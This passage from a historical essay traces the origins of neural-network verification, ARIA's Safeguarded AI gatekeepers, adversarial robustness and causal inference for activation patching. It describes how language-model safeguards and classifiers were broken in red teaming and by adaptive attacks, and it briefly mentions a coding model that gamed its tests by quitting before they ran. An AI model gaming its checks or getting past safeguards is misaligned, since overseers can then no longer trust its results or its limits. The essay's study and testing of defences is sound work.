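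Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that warns drones away from other aircraft. Its designers had replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The researchers checked ten properties. One was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit.

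Ladner and colleagues report that the checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Reluplex also found a case in which one network gave advice that its specification ruled out, which the team expected to correct by retraining. The 2026 competition used the same networks, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

### How far this is from a language model

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

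| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a region get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't alter its label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to one pixel or to all of them |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 175 billion | Not in the competition |

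GPT-3, the 2020 model on which OpenAI built InstructGPT, is about 1,300 times the size of VGG-16, and even that comparison overstates what the verifiers can do. There were only 18 tasks for VGG-16. The winner's score across all the benchmarks was so close to the maximum that it almost certainly settled some of those 18, but a tool can settle a task by finding a counterexample rather than a proof. A large network can also be easy to verify if it has few inputs, because the tool can divide the range of inputs into small pieces. One network with 67 million parameters has only two inputs.

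Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark whose organisers made transformers small enough to verify by cutting them to two or three layers (GPT-3 has 96) and replacing a standard component. The resulting models classified only about 60% of images correctly.

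Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one classifier trained this way got 83.5% right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay right under any change of up to 2 parts in 255 to each colour value. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures for a similar classifier were 57% and 35%. Even with these networks, about 5% of the checks exceeded a 1,000-second time limit.

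In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a proof can fail for the real network very close to a boundary. The organisers tightened their rules on this in 2026, and they eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

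The main problem with verifying language models is that nobody has a specification to check, and bigger computers would not solve it. "The answer doesn't help anyone make a poison" is harder to write as a formula than "the label doesn't change." In the competition's closest approach to language, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers every point in a box drawn around known ways of asking, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or any new wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

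### Proving what an AI produces

Another approach is to verify what a network produces instead of the network itself. If an AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small checker can confirm the proof quickly, even if finding it took enormous effort. This works no matter how large, strange or untrustworthy the system is.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had trained by reinforcement learning on problems stated in Lean, with Lean's checker supplying the reward. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British research agency behind Ammann's programme, David Dalrymple argues that such a reward is much harder to hack than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover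 every case. The coding model that learned to quit before its tests ran would have gained nothing from doing so if a checker had required a proof about every run.

An AI system that writes programs and proves them correct could still exploit a careless specification. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. This requirement is well known for sorting, but a missing requirement may be much harder to notice in the specification of a new 50,000-line program.

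Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, was written mostly by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, over two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But its users have to rely on that record, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to back up a claim of safety with a proof that others can check.

### Proving actions safe within a model of the world

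In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and 16 colleagues proposed an approach for AI systems that act on the world instead of writing programs. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. The group included Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, and Stuart Russell, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning.

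For example, an AI system could control a 100-litre water tank, deciding each minute how much to pump in, from 0 to 10 litres. According to the world model, customers draw between 1 and 3 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must never run dry or overflow.

A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks each proposal. At a level of x litres, it allows the system to pump u litres only if x + u − 3 is at least 0 and x + u − 1 is at most 100. At 98 litres, it rejects a proposal to pump 5, because the tank could reach 102, and pumps nothing instead. A safe choice always exists, because pumping nothing is safe at 3 litres or more and pumping 3 is safe below that. So if the level starts within the limits, it stays there. This is the same kind of invariant as Hoare's, with minutes in place of turns of the loop.

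The proof never examines the AI system inside, which can be a network of any size. But the guarantee holds only if the figure of 1 to 3 litres is accurate. If a pipe bursts and drains 20 litres a minute, the tank will empty even though the proof is still valid.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public investment in this idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to build a gatekeeper for real systems, which it hoped would provide safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan had three parts: a language and tools for writing models and checking proofs, a machine-learning team to build AI systems that could use those tools, and tests in areas such as energy networks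 and clinical trials.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that April, invited organisations to compete for £18 million to do the programme's machine-learning work. By November the agency had cancelled the competition. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that recent AI models had advanced faster than he expected, so most of what the team would have built was likely to appear anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

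ARIA then dropped a planned second round of trials on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The trials were meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open chat service. That mattered only if the most dangerous models might be kept out of general circulation, and ARIA concluded that they would not be. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, chiefly by using AI to write verified software on a scale that human teams could not afford.

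This again brings the programme close to HACMS, whose first manager, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. In September 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* opened a call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. The first decisions are due at the end of November, and the programme ends in 2027.

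### Who can write the specification

The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write the specification or the world model for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He pointed out that a proof is about symbols, so what it shows about the physical world depends on how well the symbols match that world. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one.

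Proponents reply that a world model can be incomplete if its gaps are made explicit. Ammann's plan calls for models that can include both probabilities and ranges that cannot be assigned probabilities. The specification might then cap the chance of harm relative to doing nothing. The tank model already uses such a range for demand, and widening it makes the guarantee hold under more conditions. If demand can be anywhere from 0 to 10 litres, a gatekeeper can still keep the tank within its limits, because the pump can supply 10. If demand can reach 20, no rule can guarantee this, since a long run of heavy use would empty the tank whatever the pump did. A cautious model protects against ignorance up to a point, beyond which it rules out every action. For an engineered system with known limits, the model may be able to include much more uncertainty before this happens. For DNA, it probably happens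 almost immediately, unless the gatekeeper allows only sequences already known to be safe.

Ammann also proposes monitors that compare the model with what is actually happening and raise an alarm when the two disagree. A meter showing 8 litres a minute would reveal that the assumption of 1 to 3 was wrong, and a backup controller could take over. Monitoring is good engineering practice. It would have helped with the burst pipe if the tank was fairly full, but it can't help when the first sign of the error is the harm itself.

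Her other reply is that AI can help people write specifications by asking questions, finding edge cases and exposing hidden assumptions. She accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, nearly all the remaining trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, and that people must be able to audit them. She also says that how much AI can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it is. This weakens the original appeal of the approach, which was that the AI system did not have to be trustworthy. A system that helps write the rules for the pump does have to be trustworthy, even if one that only proposes pumping rates does not.

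The objection is weakest in the area the programme has now chosen. Security engineers can state precisely that a program must never read outside its own memory, and seL4 shows that such a proof can hold up under determined attack. ARIA gives other reasons for the move, mainly the speed of AI progress and the quicker feedback in software, but the difficulty of writing specifications in other areas would also have been a reason to move.

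## Adversarial robustness, from spam filters to defending language models

Research on adversarial robustness aims to keep a system working when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. This is a narrower aim than proving the system safe, which requires a full specification that nobody can write for a language model. The field's mathematics comes from statistics of the 1930s and 1940s.

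### Planning for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald, who left Vienna for the United States in 1938, developed a general theory of making decisions from uncertain data. In his theory, every decision rule has a risk, meaning its average loss, which depends on facts the decision maker doesn't know. One way to choose among rules is minimax, which picks the rule whose largest possible risk is smallest.

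Suppose a buyer can accept a batch of parts unchecked, which costs nothing if the batch is good and 10 if it is bad. Inspecting the batch costs 2 if it is good and 3 if it is bad. The minimax choice is to inspect, because the most that can cost is 3, while accepting can cost 10. If only one batch in 100 is bad, inspecting is an expensive precaution, costing about 2 on average compared with 0.1 for accepting. Inspecting makes much more sense if a dishonest supplier knows the buyer's rule and chooses which batch to send.

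Robust optimisation applies the same idea to planning by looking for a plan that works for every value the uncertain data could take within a stated range. In 2000 Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski tested 90 standard planning problems and found that in 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the data could make the supposedly best plan break some of its limits by 50% or more.

### Spammers and intruders

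In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter gave every word a number, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in ordinary mail, and blocked a message if the total exceeded a limit. A spammer can respond by adding words with negative numbers. If a message is 3 points over the limit, adding two words worth −1.5 each is enough to get it through.

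They then built a filter to counter this. For each message that looks innocent, the new filter checks whether a spammer could have produced it with little effort from a message the original filter would have blocked. They tested both filters on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The original filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

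This result assumed that each side knew everything about the other. When the researchers let the game continue, it never settled. Words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then no longer indicated spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a filter, and studied how much attackers could learn by probing it.

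At Berkeley, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems by three questions:

- Does the attacker tamper with the training data, or only probe the finished system?
- Does the attacker want one particular failure, or will any failure do?
- Is the aim to get something harmful through, or to cause so many errors that the owner switches the system off?

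"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" assumes that attackers know which learning algorithm a system uses, as security engineers normally do, and measures security by the work an attack takes. In one of its models, a detector treats events inside a sphere as normal and keeps retraining on new data. If the detector has already learned from N normal events, moving the sphere by d times its radius takes at least N(eᵈ − 1) planted events. With N = 1,000, moving it by two radii takes at least 6,389 events, and moving it by four takes at least 53,598.

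Blaine Nelson, one of the Berkeley group, later worked with researchers in Sardinia on attacks against systems that had already been trained. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient of a detector's score to search for changes to an input that would lower the score, and tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten harmless keywords to a file was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. Attackers who had only their own copy of the detector, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well.

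Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, largely because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. A modified search that steered towards typical harmless files got past them far more often. In later research, weak attacks repeatedly made defences look strong.

### Small changes to images

The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar weakness in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). It surprised people much more because the changes were invisible. For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that made the network give a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. For a leading network of the time, the average change was less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. They called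 the altered images adversarial examples.

Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of these images. Random noise caused far fewer errors. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them almost unreadable to people, but it classified none correctly after far smaller changes chosen to cause errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem, and these show how it arises. A linear classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The total is its score, and the sign of the score decides the label. If an attacker can change every input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to lower each input that has a positive weight by ε and raise each input that has a negative weight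 by ε. The score then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a linear classifier scores images of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, so the absolute weights add up to 100. A correctly labelled image has a score of 0.8. Nobody would notice if each pixel changed by 0.01, but if every change is chosen to lower the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 100 = 1, to −0.2, and the label flips. If the same changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.01. The attack is 100 times as effective as noise of the same size because all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction.

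### Two starting points

Accounts differ on who first discovered adversarial examples. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) says the 2013 work on PDF files anticipated them, but it comes from the Sardinian group that did that work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy's group with first observing them. Both claims are reasonable, since the Sardinian attack came from security research and did not try to keep its changes invisible to people.

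Most later work on training robust networks grew out of the image research. The paper that introduced the most influential method, described below, cites Szegedy and Goodfellow but not Dalvi, Barreno or Biggio. The security researchers contributed more to how people describe and test attacks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, a group that included three of Barreno's co-authors, described the field as emerging and classified its attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Biggio and his colleague Fabio Roli later connected the histories of the security and image research in *Wild Patterns* (2017).

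Only three of the seven researchers on Szegedy's paper worked at Google, though people often describe the image research as Google's. Three others were at New York University, one of them also at Facebook, and Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal. Public money may well have supported some of them.

### Training on the worst case

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool the network and training it on them with the correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a precise objective:

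min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the network's parameters, which training adjusts.
- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε.
- L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong answer for x + δ.
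- The inner maximum is the worst the attacker can do to this input.
- The average is taken over the inputs the network will meet, and the outer minimum chooses the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to Wald. Their version is less pessimistic than his because it assumes the worst about how each photograph is changed, but not about which photographs appear.

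For a linear classifier, the change worked out above solves the inner maximization exactly. Under the logistic loss, which reward models also use, the attack raises the example image's loss from 0.37 to 0.80. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the attack rather than before it, so it discourages the network from relying on many tiny weights unless they add more to the score than an attacker can take away.

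Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry's group approximated it with repeated small steps. Each step moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then pulls any pixel that has gone too far back within the limit. Training then updates the parameters on the altered image. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this update for smooth functions, but neural networks aren't quite smooth. His 1967 book on the subject is subtitled "and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems", which suggests a military purpose but doesn't show who funded the work.

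The trained network's measured accuracy depended on the strength of the test when small colour photographs were changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 87.3% |
| Attack with one step | 56.1% |
| Attack with seven steps | 50.0% |
| Attack with 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing with only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by ten percentage points. Training for robustness also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Larger networks did better, while small ones sometimes learned nothing when trained against a strong attack.

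The objective would give a guarantee if researchers could solve the inner maximum exactly. With an approximate search, they know only that their own attacks failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting the gradients that attacks follow. They got past six of these completely and one partly. The Sardinian group had met the same problem in 2013, a search that stops because it can't find a slope.

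### Randomised smoothing

A certificate would end this cycle, but exact formal verification methods could not then handle networks large enough for detailed photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this problem by treating the network as a black box. It improved on a method that other researchers had derived from the mathematics of data privacy.

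The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel. If the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The size of a change is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

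Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Within this limit, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 each, and the answer would still be "panda".

The proof shows that, among networks that label 90% of the copies correctly, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary between "panda" and everything else. For 90% of the noise to fall on the correct side, that boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. Moving the image by less than this leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, and the same is true for any other network that labels 90% of them correctly.

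In practice, the exact probability is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they could certify the correct label for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5, and for 12% against changes of up to 3. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise and reduces accuracy.

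*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the idea to an attacker who corrupts labels in the training data, the first kind of attack in Barreno's classification. But each certificate covers only the kind of change that its noise was designed for. A certificate against small changes to pixels does not cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign.

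### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), using the example of an altered stop sign that a system read as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency said existing defences were designed only for specific attacks known in advance, and it wanted a new generation of defences. According to Intel, the company and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

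The programme's easiest results to identify are tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a test bed for running defences repeatedly against known attacks in realistic scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and matured with GARD's help. The library covers evasion, poisoning, extraction of a model and inference about its data, a broader set of security problems than small changes to images. The programme also used a public set of photographs of physical patch attacks. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that the programme's manager wanted researchers to learn how to "avoid common mistakes". He told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved because everyone was allowed to try to break it.

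DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed the programme's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The handover shows that the Pentagon wanted the tools, but not that they protect any system in use. Neither GARD nor anyone else has produced a general defence. In 2024, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory, reached about 74% accuracy under attack on the photographs from Mądry's test. The improvement from 46% took seven years and far more computing power.

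Funding for the early research was more mixed than in formal verification.

| Work | Date | Who paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax theory | 1939–1945 | Unclear | Wald's wartime research group had government money |
| Spam filtering as a game | 2004 | Sloan Foundation, in part | Acknowledgement |
| Classification of attacks | 2006 | NSF and a Homeland Security research agency | Acknowledgement |
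| Attacks on PDF malware detectors | 2013 | Sardinia's regional government, with the Humboldt Foundation | Acknowledgement |
| Adversarial examples in images | 2013 | Google, others unclear | Affiliation only |
| Min-max training | 2017 | NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation | Acknowledgement |
| Certificates from smoothing | 2019 | Bosch, in part | Acknowledgement |
| GARD | From 2019 | DARPA | DARPA's own programme |

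### Defending language models

An attacker who wants a language model to help with something dangerous writes the entire prompt and so doesn't need to hide a change. The failure is an answer the developer wanted the model to refuse, rather than a wrong label. In the min-max objective, S grows from a small region around a photograph to every text anyone could write, which is too large for any search to cover.

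Developers have therefore relied heavily on red teaming, attacking their own systems to find faults before others do. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 39,000 attacks written by hired workers. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another. Training a model to refuse the prompts that succeeded is adversarial training in which people or a second model search for the attacks.

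In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues applied Mądry's version of adversarial training to language models, which convert each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. They made small worst-case changes to those numbers during training instead of searching through possible prompts. This requires much less computing, and the resulting models also resisted attacks written as text. The method uses the same formula as Mądry's partly NSF-funded work from seven years earlier. Like other training of this kind, it can make a model refuse harmless requests if developers overdo it.

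People have nevertheless repeatedly broken the safeguards on language models, including those of the leading developers. This is one reason developers now add safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described classifiers based on a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both, and the developers vary these to resemble known attacks and train the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

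On 10,000 automatically written attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to try to break the system. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one using a single method for every level.

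Even a low false alarm rate matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the rest, it stops about 3,800 harmless requests, or 40 for every harmful one it catches.

An improved version followed in January 2026. A check that takes little compute now screens all traffic using values the main model computes internally. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more compute and reads the question and answer together. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would be about 500 requests in the example. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and they cover only a few dangerous subjects.

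Outside tests have had similar results. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Like Barreno's formula, this comparison measures security by how much work an attacker has to do.

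### What carried over from images

Critics say that a decade of research on small changes to images has contributed little to defending language models. They argue that nobody attacks a chatbot by changing each letter imperceptibly, that robustness certificates for pixels don't cover harmful requests, and that even the image problem remains unsolved. Some researchers in the field have made similar criticisms. In 2018 Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes were a poor description of most real attacks, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

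The criticism is largely right about certificates and partly right about training, where the formula carried over but its guarantee did not. It is weaker for testing methods. Researchers working on images learned to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and to test each defence with attacks designed for it. In October 2025, Carlini, who had helped expose the weak defences of 2018, and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere applied this standard to 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

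The standard of assuming a well-informed attacker carried over to language models, but many people building defences for them did not follow it. The standard came only partly from image research. Cryptographers routinely assumed such an attacker long before anyone attacked a neural network, and Barreno and colleagues brought the assumption into machine learning in 2006, with funding from NSF and the Department of Homeland Security.

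## Causal inference, from guinea-pig breeding to explaining neural networks

Attacking a model can reveal inputs that make it fail, but not which part of the network causes the failure. Activation patching can help find that part. Its formulas come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The field's oldest method began with research on the white patches of guinea pigs.

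### Wright's diagrams

Sewall Wright joined the US Department of Agriculture in 1915 and took over the analysis of a guinea-pig colony in which brothers had been mated with sisters in some families for many generations (Crow 1994, *Sewall Wright*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences). He wanted to know why some animals had more white fur than others. Heredity, the conditions a litter shared and accidents of development could all contribute. Littermates share genes and surroundings, so the correlation between their coats reflects only the combined effect of the two.

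In *The Relative Importance of Heredity and Environment in Determining the Piebald Pattern* (1920), Wright drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave each arrow a number, the path coefficient, that measures the strength of the influence. He assumed every influence was linear. A path's contribution to a correlation is then the product of the coefficients along it, and the correlation between two variables is the sum of the contributions of the paths that connect them.

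Let h, e and d be the coefficients of the arrows that run into an animal's coat from heredity, shared conditions and accidents of development. Mendel's laws supply the coefficients for the inheritance of genes, which leaves three equations:

- h² + e² + d² = 1, because the three causes account for all the variation.
- The correlation between parent and offspring is h²/2.
- The correlation between littermates is h²/2 + e², because they are connected through each parent (h²/4 apiece) and through their shared conditions.

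Wright found that in a group that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and irregular development for 57.5%, leaving almost nothing for shared conditions (Dong, 2024, *Wright's path analysis*). These shares imply a correlation of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates. In a highly inbred family, heredity's share fell to about 3%, as expected for animals that were genetically almost identical.

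The Department paid Wright's salary and kept the animals, but it may not have paid for the original idea. In *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), Wright dated the method to a 1918 paper he published while at the Department. Shipley (2016), in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*, says Wright had invented it in graduate school.

The Department also delayed publication of Wright's most ambitious use of the method, a study of hog production and prices. He had calculated 510 correlations by hand and explained 80% of the variation, mostly by changes in the corn crop. Crow writes that people thought it improper for an animal husbandman to publish on economics. The paper came out in 1925, after Henry Wallace persuaded his father, the secretary of agriculture, to step in.

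For the next 40 years hardly anyone outside animal breeding used path analysis. Crow attributes this to the fact that nobody could apply it routinely, since the user has to start with a hypothesis and draw it. Dong adds that Karl Pearson, then a dominant figure in statistics, rejected causation as unscientific, and that statisticians did not yet have the tools to state and test the method's assumptions. Social scientists rediscovered path analysis in the 1960s.

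### Observing and intervening

Other researchers started from experiments. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, who was working on crop trials in Poland, supposed that each plot has a possible yield for every variety a farmer could plant there, though the farmer sees only one of these yields. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), Donald Rubin made this idea of potential outcomes the basis of a general approach. Suppose a patient would recover in five days with a drug and in eight without it. The drug's effect is three days, but no doctor can observe both numbers. A randomised trial instead compares two similar groups, so it measures the average effect and not the effect on any one person.

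When researchers cannot run a trial, they need a way to state what they assume about causes. A causal graph does this with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), by the Carnegie Mellon University philosophers Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, gave procedures for working out from data which graphs are possible and for predicting the effects of changing a variable.

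Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that their book inspired much of his *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). Much as in Wright's diagrams, which Pearl cites, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, but Pearl's equations need not be linear. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

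Seeing that X has some value is different, because the observer also learns something about X's causes. Pearl uses the example of farmers who fumigate their fields against worms. Suppose half the fields are badly infested, and farmers fumigate 80% of those fields but only 20% of the others.

| Field | Yield with fumigation | Yield without |
|---|---|---|
| Badly infested | 6 | 4 |
| Others | 10 | 8 |

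Fumigation adds 2 to the yield in both kinds of field. But the fumigated fields average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 and the rest average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2, so fumigation appears to do harm. To predict the effect of an intervention, the analyst weights each kind of field by its share of all fields, which gives 8 with fumigation and 6 without. In symbols,

P(y | set X to x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

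where z is the level of infestation. Pearl's graphs show which variables an analyst has to include in z for this formula to be right.

The formula fails if a cause is missing from the graph. In a comment published with the article, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that epidemiologists are cautious because there may be hidden common causes, and that this caution is wise. Pearl's method shows what follows from a graph, but it doesn't establish that the graph is right.

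### Direct and indirect effects

A drug may work partly by itself and partly by changing something else, such as how much aspirin the patient takes. Wright's method separates these two effects when all the relationships are linear. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper, extended the separation to equations of any kind.

Suppose that X affects Y both directly and through M:

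M = 0.5X

Y = 2X + 3M

If X rises from 0 to 1, Pearl's definitions give three quantities:

- The total effect is the change in Y when M responds as usual. M rises to 0.5, and Y rises to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.
- The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X rises but M keeps its old value of 0. Y rises to 2.
- The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays at 0 but M takes the value it would have had if X had risen. Y rises to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

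The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Wright's rule of multiplying along the path gives the same indirect effect, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

In medicine these quantities are very hard to measure. To find the natural indirect effect, a researcher would have to withhold the drug from a patient but give them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The researcher can learn that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and then it's too late to observe the same patient untreated. Pearl credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with this objection, and he could answer it only by adding assumptions about the graph.

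### Patching a neuron

Now let X indicate which of two prompts a neural network receives (0 for the first, 1 for the second), M the activation of a neuron (the number it produces) and Y the network's score for a particular answer. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on the second prompt and records the neuron's activation, which is 0.5. The researcher then runs the first prompt, overwrites the neuron's activation with 0.5, and lets the rest of the network continue. The score rises from 0 to 1.5, so the natural indirect effect is 1.5.

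Neither of the difficulties with patients arises in a neural network. A researcher can run the same network twice under identical conditions and copy any value from one run to the other. Hidden common causes are not a problem because every connection in the network is recorded. Pearl also showed that effects along some routes through a graph can't be calculated from ordinary data, even when the graph has no hidden causes. In a network, a researcher can measure these effects by replacing the value that one component passes to another and leaving everything else unchanged.

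Neural networks are not linear, though, so the effects of the separate routes need not add up to the total effect. Two other rules for Y, both with M = X, illustrate this. Under the first, Y = X × M, so Y is nonzero only if both routes are active. Under the second, Y is the larger of X and M, so one active route is enough. The last column shows how much Y falls when X is 1 and the researcher sets M back to 0.

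| Rule for Y | Total effect | Direct | Indirect | Direct + indirect | Lost when M is set back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 3M, with M = 0.5X | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| X × M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger of X and M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

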